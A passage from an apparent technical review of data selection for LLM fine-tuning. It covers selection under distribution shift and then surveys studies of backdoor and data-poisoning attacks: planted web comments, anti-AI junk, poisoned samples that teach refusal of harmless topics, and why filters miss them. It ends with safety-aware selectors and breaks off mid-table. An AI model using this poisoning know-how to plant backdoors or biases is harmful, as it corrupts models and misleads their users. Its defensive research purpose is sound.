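This is the formula for reducible loss, with a slightly retrained copy of the current model as the reference model. Unlike LESS, the method needs only forward passes over the pool.

Jain and colleagues began with a pool of 36,864 instruction examples and trained Llama 3 8B on a random 4,096 of them for four passes. After each pass, they trained a copy of the model on 1,024 target examples at a tenth of the learning rate and scored the rest of the pool. They also tried scoring examples by the absolute size of the change. Half of the final training set of up to 8,192 examples was high-scoring and half was random. To keep short responses from dominating, they took equal numbers of high-scoring examples from ten length bands.

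The pools came from Slim Orca and two versions of Alpaca, which are sets of instructions with answers written by OpenAI's models. The table compares ToV's loss on new target data with that of other methods, using 8,192 examples and averages over ten runs. Maximum uncertainty is a form of uncertainty sampling.

| Target | Pool | Against random | Against maximum uncertainty | Against LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
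| Slim Orca | Slim Orca only | Slightly better | Better | Better |
| Slim Orca | All three sets | Better | Better | Better |
| Slim Orca | Both Alpaca sets | Better | Better | Slightly worse |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | All three sets | Better | Better | Better |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | Slim Orca and Alpaca GPT-3.5 | Better | Better | Better |

ToV's advantage over random sampling was small when the pool and the target came from the same dataset, because a random sample already has the right mix. ToV also helped when the pool contained no target data. In some cases, it reduced the loss as much as doubling the number of selected examples did. Jain and colleagues tuned the learning rate for random sampling, so the comparison slightly favours the baseline.

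A repeat of the test used a smaller model that learns to spot people's names in text. ToV again beat random sampling across six combinations of pool and target. Selecting by maximum uncertainty helped in most of them, though it had not helped for instructions. LESS brought no clear improvement.

These results are good by the standards of the field, since few selection studies use ten fresh samples. But the experiments measure loss, and Nayak and colleagues found that a lower loss on the target set doesn't always bring better answers. Jain and colleagues also didn't try the obvious baseline of taking the selector's 1,024 examples of exactly the right kind of data and adding them to a random training set.

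In the DynaHate experiment, where the training and test data differed, LESS used validation examples from DynaHate and did better than methods that selected difficult or diverse examples. Without this mismatch, no selection rule was consistently best, and methods used outside the setting they were designed for often did worse than random sampling.

However, LESS had a serious fault on CAD, where only 10 per cent of the posts are hateful. It selected almost exclusively harmless posts, and few hateful ones appeared until it was keeping 90 per cent of the data. The reason is visible in the gradient of a simple two-way classifier's last layer,

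g = −y h / (1 + eᶻ),

where y is +1 for a hateful post and −1 for a harmless one, h is the model's internal representation of the post, and z is large when the model is confidently right. Two posts with similar wording but opposite labels have similar h and opposite y, so their gradients point in opposite directions. If most validation examples are harmless, harmless training examples match them best. LESS worked well on such data only after the researchers forced it to keep the original ratio of labels.

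Even a shift towards the target set needs some care, because the selector may follow the majority of the target examples and neglect the rest.

### When the data shift away from the target set

A developer who fine-tunes a model for medicine will probably still want it to do arithmetic and avoid stereotypes. Jung and colleagues designed SAFE-DRIFT for this situation. It needs a target set for the new ability and a reference set of prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

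If g is the gradient of the target loss and Δ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the parameters, the method looks for the Δ that solves

maximise −g · Δ, subject to ½ Δ · FΔ ≤ ρ and |Δ| ≤ ε.

The first expression is the expected improvement on the target. F is the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's predictions on the reference prompts shift for a small change in each direction. For small changes, ½ Δ · FΔ approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, so ρ limits the unwanted change. The limit ε keeps the step small enough for these approximations to hold.

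When both limits bind, the best step is proportional to

−(F + αI)⁻¹ g,

where I is the identity matrix and the limits determine the number α. Suppose a model has two parameters, and ordinary gradient descent would change them in the proportion 2 to 1. Suppose also that changing the first parameter disturbs the reference predictions 25 times as much, so that F has 25 and 1 on its diagonal. With α = 1, the step becomes proportional to (2/26, 1/2), or about (0.08, 0.5). The model now learns the new task mainly through the second parameter.

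SAFE-DRIFT then selects samples from the pool one at a time so that their average gradient comes close to this step. To reduce computation, it compresses all the gradients to a few hundred numbers or fewer. Like LESS, it selects the data once, before fine-tuning starts. It chooses the data using the same kind of information about sensitive parameters that EWC uses to restrict training.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on versions of OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion parameters. The table shows how much fine-tuning changed each score, averaged over three runs. Most figures are points out of 100, but StereoSet and ESConv have their own scales. The diversity method is Prismatic Synthesis, which groups samples by gradient and favours groups with few members.

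| New task and share of pool kept | Test | Random | LESS | Diversity | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 15% | HumanEval (target) | +13.6 | +11.6 | +11.8 | +13.2 |
| | StereoSet (closer to zero is better) | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.15 |
| Medicine, 25% | MedQA (target) | +3.3 | +2.1 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| | TruthfulQA | −6.9 | −6.2 | −8.0 | −3.8 |
| | BBQ | −2.6 | +1.4 | −7.1 | +0.7 |
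| Emotional support, 10% | ESConv (target) | +0.047 | +0.053 | +0.037 | +0.039 |
| | GSM8K | +6.4 | +7.2 | +6.9 | +8.4 |
| | MMLU | +3.0 | +3.9 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Following instructions, 5% | IFEval (target) | +3.5 | +2.2 | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| | MMLU | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

StereoSet and BBQ test for social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. SAFE-DRIFT had the best or tied-best result on five of the six measures outside the target task, but its results on the targets ranged from the best in the table to the worst. The StereoSet result is less certain than it looks, because its standard deviation across the three runs was 0.66.

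In the medical experiment, SAFE-DRIFT gained less than half as much on MedQA as random sampling did and lost roughly half as much on TruthfulQA. A model that learns less usually forgets less too, so stopping training early could provide some of this protection. Jung and colleagues offer another explanation, estimating that 77 per cent of the samples in the medical pool would improve the target partly by moving the model in directions that also affect the reference behaviour. The figure was 8 per cent in the emotional support pool, where every method improved scores on general tests.

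Comparing LESS with random sampling gives more direct evidence on whether ordinary targeted selection does harm elsewhere. LESS did better than random sampling on five of the six measures outside the target tasks. The differences are mostly small, and in the medical and instruction-following experiments the models trained on LESS's selections had also learned less of the target task. Still, these results do not support the fear that choosing data for one task must damage a model more widely than fine-tuning on randomly chosen data does. In Liang and colleagues' DataFlex experiments, LESS also did about as well as random sampling on untargeted tests.

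A narrow data selection may do less harm in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The base model already has broad abilities when fine-tuning starts, and a narrow selection can only disturb them. In pretraining, the model may never learn a dialect or subject that the selector drops. None of the experiments in this table tests this pretraining risk.

Jung and colleagues also compared SAFE-DRIFT with replay. On the programming task, they mixed reference examples into the training data of other methods, up to 20 per cent of the total. SAFE-DRIFT still had the largest gain on the target and the smallest change in reference predictions. But the replayed examples came from StereoSet, and replaying the model's original training data might have protected it better.

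SAFE-DRIFT is less exact in practice than in theory. It controls the predicted change in reference behaviour, and on the same task with five models from two families, it always had the smallest predicted change. But its measured change was the smallest for only two of the five models. The formula describes only one small step of the many in fine-tuning.

### When nobody foresaw the shift

SAFE-DRIFT's protection depends on what the reference set covers. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the method may underestimate how much the model has changed if the set leaves something out. They did find some protection for behaviour outside the set, as the model's BBQ score stayed above its original level when they left BBQ out. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, SAFE-DRIFT with combined reference sets did about as well as the other selectors.

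Yang and colleagues study the effects of later training as well as later data. They describe fine-tuning a model in stages on general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety, with each selector keeping 25 per cent of the data. The table gives scores on the current stage, on shifted or held-out tests, and on the model's worst task. Forgetting is the average drop from the best earlier score, so lower is better.

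| Selector | Current stage | Shifted tests | Worst task | Forgetting | Gradient concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 4.8 | 0.31 |
| High loss | 61.9 | 48.1 | 43.2 | 8.6 | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 62.4 | 46.5 | 41.7 | 9.4 | 0.63 |
| Quality | 61.1 | 50.2 | 44.9 | 7.5 | 0.49 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 55.7 | 50.6 | 4.3 | 0.27 |
| Utility with diversity | 62.0 | 55.0 | 49.4 | 5.5 | 0.39 |
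| LHAS | 61.4 | 58.2 | 53.1 | 3.9 | 0.25 |

High-loss selection scored 3.7 points above random sampling on the current stage but 5.9 points below it on the shifted tests. Gradient selection, which picks samples whose gradients are large or match the current objective, had the best score on the current stage. A developer who looked only at that stage would have chosen the method with the worst score on the shifted tests.

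These numbers are harder to trust than the others in this section because Yang and colleagues don't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the experiment. They describe their model only as "8B-class", list some of the datasets as alternatives, such as "OpenHermes or UltraChat", and don't say which shifted tests make up the score. The table illustrates how selection might backfire, but it is weak evidence about how large the effect is.

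The last column measures whether the selected samples all push the model the same way. For a set of samples S with gradients g(x), let M be the average of g(x)g(x)ᵀ over S. Then

concentration = (largest eigenvalue of M) / (sum of all eigenvalues of M).

The concentration is the share of the total squared gradient that lies along the most common direction. For four samples with gradients of equal length, it is 1 if all four point the same way, and 0.5 if two point one way and two at right angles to them. The measure does not depend on sign, so two samples with exactly opposite gradients also have a concentration of 1, even though they cancel out in the update.

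Gradient concentration explains the results better than difficulty does. Quality selection picked easier samples than random sampling, and high-loss selection picked harder ones, but both had concentrated gradients and did worse than random sampling on the shifted tests. Across the selectors, more concentrated gradients went with lower shifted scores, except that random sampling and utility with diversity were in the opposite order. There were only seven selectors, though, so some other difference between them could produce the same pattern.

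Yang and colleagues also prove a simple proposition about why equal gains now can have unequal costs later. They suppose that the loss on the next task is a bowl with its lowest point at θ*, and that H describes how steeply its sides curve. If the selected samples have the average gradient ḡ, then after one step

new loss = old loss − η ḡ · H(θ − θ*) + ½ η² ḡ · Hḡ.

For a small step, the last term hardly matters. The middle term depends on how closely the update's direction matches the one the next task requires, and a selector that uses only the current task doesn't measure this.

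Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, that both start at zero. The current loss is (a − 1)² and the next task's loss will be (b − 1)². Training on one selector's data moves the model to a = 0.1, b = 0.1, and training on another's moves it to a = 0.1, b = −0.1. Both reduce the current loss from 1 to 0.81, but the next task's loss falls to 0.81 in the first case and rises to 1.21 in the second.

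The proposition shows that such a difference is possible, but not that high-loss selection will usually do worse. A concentrated update gives the model a head start if the next task happens to need the same direction, but may otherwise give it little or nothing. Yang and colleagues found that the harm was greatest when consecutive stages had little in common, such as mathematics followed by code or safety. When the stages were similar, selecting by loss or gradient could help with the next one. They conclude that short-sighted selection is acceptable if nobody will update the model again, or if the next update will be very similar to the current one.

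The poor result for high-loss selection conflicts with the prediction in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* that difficult examples would help with unfamiliar data. Both could be right in their own settings, since the prediction concerns hard examples that lack a misleading shortcut, while high-loss selection also picks up outliers and can take most of its examples from a few skills. The amount of data may matter too. In the same paper, training on the hardest examples gave competitive results when the researchers kept more than 30 per cent of the data but was about as good as guessing when they kept less, and Yang and colleagues kept 25 per cent.

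LHAS, the paper's own method, is designed to avoid narrow updates. It scores samples for usefulness and diversity, adds credit for covering skills that earlier selections missed and for helping with a small mixture of possible future tasks, and subtracts a penalty for repeating the same kind of sample. It had the best shifted score in the table but scored one point lower than gradient selection on the current stage. However, the sample of future tasks gives LHAS information that random sampling doesn't have, and the results don't separate that advantage from the benefit of broader coverage. Some of the gain may disappear if the actual future tasks are nothing like the sampled ones.

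Keeping more data did not narrow the gap between high-loss selection and random sampling. On a combined score for long-term performance, high-loss selection was 0.07 lower whether both methods kept 10 per cent of the pool or half.

Keeping some random samples, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest, is a sensible precaution against unforeseen change, and Jain and colleagues found that it need not hurt performance much. In three of their five instruction experiments, the half-random training set gave a lower target loss than one made up entirely of high-scoring examples. But random samples can't supply anything the pool lacks. A model trained only on the old web pages in TiC-LM, for instance, could not have learned about later events, however those pages were selected.

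### Which users pay for a better average

A model's average accuracy can rise while its accuracy for a minority of users falls. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's users write standard English and 10 per cent write a dialect, and the model answers 95 per cent of the first group's questions correctly and 50 per cent of the second's. The average is 90.5 per cent. If training on selected data changes the two figures to 97 and 40 per cent, the average rises to 91.3 per cent, even though accuracy for dialect speakers has dropped by 10 percentage points.

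Worst-group accuracy, the score for the group the model serves worst, would show this, but none of the selection experiments in this section reports it. The closest measure is the worst-task score from Yang and colleagues, on which the high-loss, gradient and quality selectors all scored about five to eight points below random sampling. But that score compares tasks, such as coding, rather than groups of people, and a model can do equally well on every task while failing the same users on all of them.

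The limited evidence about groups concerns the selected data and reveals little about the finished model. LESS nearly eliminated hateful posts from its selection on CAD, much as the pruning scores of Sorscher and colleagues left some image categories underrepresented. Setting each category's share by hand can correct this, but only if the categories are labelled. Seegmiller and Preum had to infer their groups from internet addresses and patterns of use, and most training data include neither.

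### An affordable experiment

The WildChat groups would make a good test of selection under shift. A researcher could pool the prompts from seven of the eight types of user, build a target set from one of the seven, and compare a selector with random samples with the same number of tokens. Testing on new prompts from the target group would show the effect of a shift towards the target set, and testing on the other six groups would show the effect of a shift away from it. The eighth group, left out of the pool, could stand in for users nobody had planned for. The researcher would need to remove near copies as well as exact duplicates, and report each group's score alongside the average.

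Seegmiller and Preum estimate that one of their fine-tuning runs took about two hours on a single A100 GPU. At that rate, training seven selected models, one for each possible target group, and three random baselines would take about 20 hours for each choice of excluded group, plus time to score the pool and judge the answers. As a further check, Yang and colleagues recommend fine-tuning each finished model on a later task that the selector never saw and measuring how quickly the model learns it.

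## Do general-purpose selectors remove poisoned samples?

General-purpose selectors remove many poisoned samples that look like junk but keep most that resemble ordinary text. Their scores measure how useful or well written a sample appears, and an attacker can write useful, fluent text.

### Useless or hostile

A sample has low utility if training on it adds little to the abilities the developer wants. It is hostile if somebody planted it to make the model misbehave. A page of scrambled characters usually has low utility but isn't hostile. A clear, grammatical comparison of two car makers may be both useful and hostile, because it can teach a model true facts about cars along with a bias that somebody planted.

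Large amounts of text with low quality scores can even be useful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared pretraining on a pool of web text with pretraining on several filtered versions of it, and the unfiltered pool eventually gave the best results.

Utility scores are especially poor at detecting backdoors, which are bad behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. If the target set or other trusted text used to compute a utility score never contains the trigger, the backdoor has almost no effect on the score, and a poisoned sample can score well because of its ordinary text. Standard benchmarks miss backdoors for the same reason.

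### Why the number matters more than the share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise.

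The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned samples worked.

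How much a filter must remove depends on how many poisoned documents the pool contains. If a pool contains 2,500 and a filter removes 90 per cent of them, 250 remain. If it contains 500, the same filter leaves 50, fewer than the number that failed to poison the model in these experiments. An imperfect filter can stop a small attack, but the developer rarely knows how many poisoned documents were in the pool before filtering.

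The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, and others may need more or fewer. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch languages. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The planted behaviour survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models, while average benchmark scores after pretraining stayed within a point of those of unpoisoned models.

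General damage from bad text depends more on its share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a vary with the model's size and the length of training. If a is 1, removing 90 per cent of the bad text prevents about 90 per cent of the damage. If a is 0.5, it prevents about 68 per cent. A filter that misses some bad text is still worth having for this purpose, but the remaining text may be enough to plant a backdoor.

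Any test of a selector as a defence also needs a random baseline. Keeping a random tenth of a pool removes about 90 per cent of the poisoned samples without scoring anything. A fairer measure is

relative survival = share of poisoned samples kept / share of ordinary samples kept.

A value of 1 means the selector is no better than chance at removing poison. A value above 1 means the data it keeps has a larger share of poisoned samples than the original pool.

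### Planted comments on web pages

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text planted in public comments would reach a training set. Their analysis, called HalfLife, follows the text through crawling, extraction and filtering. They replaced existing comments with short questions and answers in saved copies of web pages, so they posted nothing on real websites.

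They found comments on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 crawled pages. Extraction, which turns a web page into plain text, kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. Of these, 5.5 per cent passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an openly documented pretraining dataset. The chance that a crawled page would carry a planted comment into the training data was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

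The filters rejected most of these pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text. Rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8 per cent of the pages, the English-language checks passed 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of the remainder, so about 5.5 per cent passed all three stages. The rate for pages with their original comments was 7.2 per cent. Pages with planted text therefore survived about 0.76 times as often as pages with their original comments, which means the filters did only slightly better than chance at removing the planted text.

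Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent is more than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of the documents in Dolma 3. But their figure is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's is a share of the finished dataset. Since the filters discard most crawled pages, planted comments could make up more than 0.13 per cent of what remains. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that an attacker posts on every page with comments, and it doesn't account for spam protection that isn't visible in a page's code. Production crawlers and private filters may also give different results.

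Whether poisoned text reaches the training data also depends on its route. Graf and colleagues found that no advertiser's text from automated advertisements would reach the training data, because browsers load it separately from the page. Extraction blocks this route completely, although nobody designed it as a defence.

Some developers have an LLM rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. In a test, only about 1 per cent of planted gibberish survived the rewriting, but 65 per cent of fluent claims favouring one company did. Rewriting is therefore much less effective against biased text than against text that looks wrong.

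Graf and colleagues tested whether such claims affect a model by planting text that favoured one company over a rival, using three pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. They measured how often the models preferred the favoured company in new comparisons. The table shows how much this rate differed, in percentage points, from that of a clean model of the same size when planted text made up 0.001 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens.

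| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% | After fine-tuning, 0.001% | After fine-tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples removed much of the effect. At the higher rate, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of it and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. Each score is based on only 20 test comparisons per pair of companies, so the small differences that remain in the largest models may be noise.

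At the lower rate, the effect before fine-tuning was almost four times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. This may be because the biggest model saw more planted tokens. Every model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.001 per cent of the training data was about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the biggest. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data.

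After fine-tuning, larger models showed a weaker effect here but a stronger one in Hu and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that a preference between companies can influence ordinary answers, so training on ordinary conversations can change it, whereas a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, so training on clean data has little to correct. The two experiments also used different models and training data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

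### Deliberate junk

Some opponents of AI serve junk to the crawlers that collect training data. One service, Poison Fountain, generates fluent text and code containing deliberate errors. Other tools trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran the output of three such tools through reproductions of four public curation pipelines: FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-Baseline for text, and StarCoder2 for code. The table shows how much text passed each of the three text pipelines.

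| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Crawler traps | 0–6.7% | 3.6–3.8% | 0–2.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

DCLM-Baseline rejected nearly 99 per cent of the pages already in FineWeb and almost all the genuine documentation, so its high rejection rate for the faulty text is weak evidence that it can find errors. Most of the faulty text that the pipelines removed failed a single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, and real technical documentation failed that rule even more often.

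The faulty text also passed the FineWeb and C4 pipelines more often than unfiltered web pages did, but this comparison exaggerates the problem because the pipelines mostly keep English text and only 28 per cent of the unfiltered pages were in English.

The code results are clearer. Poison Fountain's code passed StarCoder2's filters 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95.0 per cent for unfiltered code from GitHub, a relative survival of 0.99. Human reviewers had found errors in 66.5 per cent of a sample of Poison Fountain's code, and in 65.2 per cent of the sampled documents that passed the filters. The filters checked whether code looked like a working program, and nearly all of Poison Fountain's code did.

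Learned quality classifiers did no better. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, against 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb pages. DCLM-Baseline's classifier, applied on its own, scored 42.6 per cent of the faulty text above its threshold but only 11.2 per cent of real English web pages. These classifiers give fluent technical prose good scores whether or not it is correct. Using a general LLM to find the errors may not help much either. Six LLMs given the human reviewers' written criteria agreed with the reviewers' judgements at a kappa of 0.16 to 0.57.

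Zhang and colleagues also tested three published sets of poisoned samples, each paired with clean originals. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

Some of this junk has reached real datasets. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools. Zhang and colleagues found one page from a crawler trap among the more than 443 million documents from two earlier crawls in the released FineWeb dataset. They didn't train any models on the junk, so its effect is unknown. Documents with errors scattered across many subjects may do less harm than the same number of documents that all teach one behaviour, though a model could still absorb individual false facts.

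### Screening fine-tuning data

Poisoned samples have also been hard to find in fine-tuning sets, which are small enough to examine far more closely than a web crawl. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of filters on 100 poisoned samples among 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. The filters included several kinds of anomaly detection and an LLM judge that assessed relevance, safety and privacy. Most versions found none of the poisoned samples. The best missed most of them and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding every poisoned sample without a false alarm. The poisoned samples looked like normal, relevant training examples.

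Filters do much better when an attacker doesn't try to write realistic text. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned sample as low quality, and a simple perplexity filter also looked promising. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that quality-based selection removes many openly harmful samples, but that some harmful samples pass and still weaken a model's safety training.

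### Selecting by loss

Poisoned samples often contradict clean data, which makes them hard to predict and gives them high loss. A selector used as a defence may therefore drop high-loss samples, while one used to find useful data may keep them.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the defensive version and tested it on a three-billion-parameter model with 100 deliberately mislabelled samples. After two passes through the data, dropping the 6.3 per cent of samples with the highest loss removed half of the poison, a relative survival of about 0.53. Retraining on the remaining data reduced the attack's success rate to 35.2 per cent and lowered validation accuracy by 3 per cent.

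The result depended on when the loss was measured. With a model that had not yet trained on the data, removing half of the poison required dropping 22.4 per cent of the dataset. After six passes over the data, it required dropping 53.2 per cent, slightly worse than chance, because the model had learned the poisoned samples and their loss was no longer high.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tried the same defence against samples that teach a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic. They fine-tuned Llama-7B for six passes on 10,000 samples, of which 1 per cent were poisoned. Dropping the half with the highest loss removed 48 per cent of the poisoned samples, whereas dropping half at random would remove 50 per cent on average.

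Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that these samples were easy to learn because the original model already knew how to refuse requests. That is plausible, but six passes is also when the defence failed in the 2023 experiment. Measuring the loss after two passes would help separate the two explanations.

Other research confirms that poisoned samples are not reliably hard or easy. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) flags the samples that a model learns fastest as suspect, because the loss fell faster on backdoor samples than on clean ones. In *Setting the Trap* (2023), this approach worked poorly with pretrained language models, which learned the intended task before the backdoor. Fewer than 20 per cent of the flagged samples were poisoned.

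An invented example shows why the two loss rules fail in opposite ways. A pool contains 10,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, and each rule keeps half. Early in training, 90 of the poisoned samples are in the high-loss half, but only 10 are in that half later. The table shows how many poisoned samples each rule keeps.

| Rule | Early, when the poison is hard | Later, when the poison is easy |
|---|---|---|
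| Keep the high-loss half | 90 | 10 |
| Drop the high-loss half | 10 | 90 |
| Keep a random half | 50 | 50 |

The rule that keeps high-loss samples selects poisoned ones until the model has learned from them. The rule that drops high-loss samples removes most of the poison at first, but if the model learns the attacker's pattern from the few poisoned samples that get through, its loss on the others falls and the rule starts to keep them. Rescoring the pool during training, as active selectors do, doesn't solve either problem.

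Like the first rule, uncertainty sampling can make poisoning worse. In an image experiment in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021), an active learner requested labels for exactly the 500 poisoned images in the pool, whereas random sampling would have chosen 12.6 per cent of them. Accuracy fell by as much as 50 percentage points in these tests. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) also reports that attacks succeeded considerably more often with uncertainty-based selection than with random selection.

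Reducible loss worked well despite the random label errors that Mindermann and colleagues introduced, but a deliberate attack is much harder to handle. The method depends on a reference model trained on clean data. If that model has learned the same poison from the same web crawl, its loss on the poisoned samples will be low, and subtracting it will leave them with high scores.

### Checking the source

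Checks on where text came from can work even when poisoned text looks normal. Graf and colleagues suggest separating user comments from the main text of a page, so that developers can filter them differently or remove them. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare successive crawls of a page to spot new comments. Zhang and colleagues recommend using public reports of sites that serve junk, since Reddit users had mentioned all three sites they traced. For code, they suggest checking that the functions it calls exist and that it does what it should.

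These checks also have drawbacks. Comments contain much informal writing, which quality filters already tend to discard, so removing all comments would narrow the training data further. A source check also can't catch an attacker who controls a trusted source. But it provides information that a utility score lacks, and developers can use it before any training.

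## Can selectors built for safety keep a fine-tuned model safe?

Selectors built for safety can prevent much of the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's refusals, and the best results so far come from combining selection with training on examples of refusing. When a developer only removes risky samples, the model can still end up far less safe than before fine-tuning. Most of the tests use openly harmful requests similar to the trusted examples the selectors rely on, so they provide little evidence about subtler harms.

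### Damage from harmless-looking data

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in 2024 with Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used instruction datasets.

A small part of the fine-tuning data can cause much of the loss in safety. In *What's in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson looked for harmless samples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on 100 of these samples raised a model's attack success rate (the share of harmful requests it answers) above 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 random samples. Many of the 100 selected samples were lists, bullet points or maths questions.

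Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, looked for the cause inside Llama3-8B-Instruct. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's internal states still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they had shifted in a direction associated with complying, so the model was more inclined to answer harmful prompts anyway. This would explain why toxicity filters miss the samples responsible. A friendly answer about parenting contains nothing toxic, but it is another example of complying with a request.

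### Ranking samples against a safe dataset

SEAL, a method that Shen, Chen and colleagues published in 2025, treats selection as one optimisation problem inside another:

choose w to minimise L_safe(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) minimises Σ σᵢ(w) L(xᵢ; θ).

The inner problem is to fine-tune a model on the user's data, with weight σᵢ(w) on sample i. The outer problem is to set the weights so that the resulting model has a low loss on a trusted safe dataset.

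Solving this exactly would mean fine-tuning again after every change to the weights. SEAL instead compares two models, one that learns both the task and the safe data and one that learns only the task. A sample moves down the ranking if the first model predicts it much worse than the second:

conflict = L(x; task and safety) − L(x; task only).

Suppose a tutoring answer has losses of 0.6 and 0.5 under the two models, and instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house have losses of 2.4 and 0.6. The conflict is the difference between the two losses, which is 0.1 for the tutoring answer and 1.8 for the burglary instructions. Reducible loss uses the same subtraction for the opposite purpose. It would keep the burglary instructions, because their low loss under a task-only reference model means they are learnable.

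Training SEAL's ranker takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues needed 40 hours on two graphics processors to rank 10,000 Alpaca samples.

### Learning the weights during fine-tuning

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS) for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. A customer may upload harmful samples. The company doesn't know how many, but it has a set of harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

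At each step, the software updates the model on a batch of safe examples together with a weighted batch of the customer's data. It then updates the weights. The full method adds random noise so that the weights behave like draws from a probability distribution, hence "Bayesian". Without the noise and some constants, the update is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η pᵢ (Lᵢ − L̄),

where pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σ exp(wⱼ) is sample i's share of the total weight, Lᵢ is its loss, and L̄ is the weighted average loss. Samples with above-average loss lose weight and the others gain it.

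Suppose four samples start with equal shares of 25 per cent. Three have a loss of 0.5 and the fourth has a loss of 2.5, so the average is 1.0. With η = 1, one update cuts the fourth sample's share to about 17 per cent and raises the others to about 28 per cent each.

Harmful samples have a high loss in BDS because the safe examples train the model to do the opposite. For example, a model that is learning to refuse requests for weapons will assign a low probability to a helpful answer. Ordinary loss filters stop working once a model has learned the poisoned samples, but in BDS the safe examples keep counteracting that learning, so the loss stays high.

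The original derivation subtracts the loss of a task-only model, as SEAL does. Hu and colleagues drop this term because they assume it is close to zero. This avoids the need for a second model, but without the term BDS can't distinguish a sample that conflicts with safety from one that is merely difficult. Dropping it did no obvious harm on school maths problems, where BDS reached 18.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 15.2 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. A mixed dataset with a few unusually hard subjects would be a tougher test.

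The table shows results for Llama2-7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 samples, a mixture of harmful samples and film-review sentences to classify. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers labelled unsafe by a moderation model when it is tested on 1,000 harmful prompts. Booster is an earlier defence that simulates an attack before fine-tuning.

| Harmful share of data | Ordinary: harmful score | Booster: harmful score | BDS: harmful score | BDS: task accuracy |
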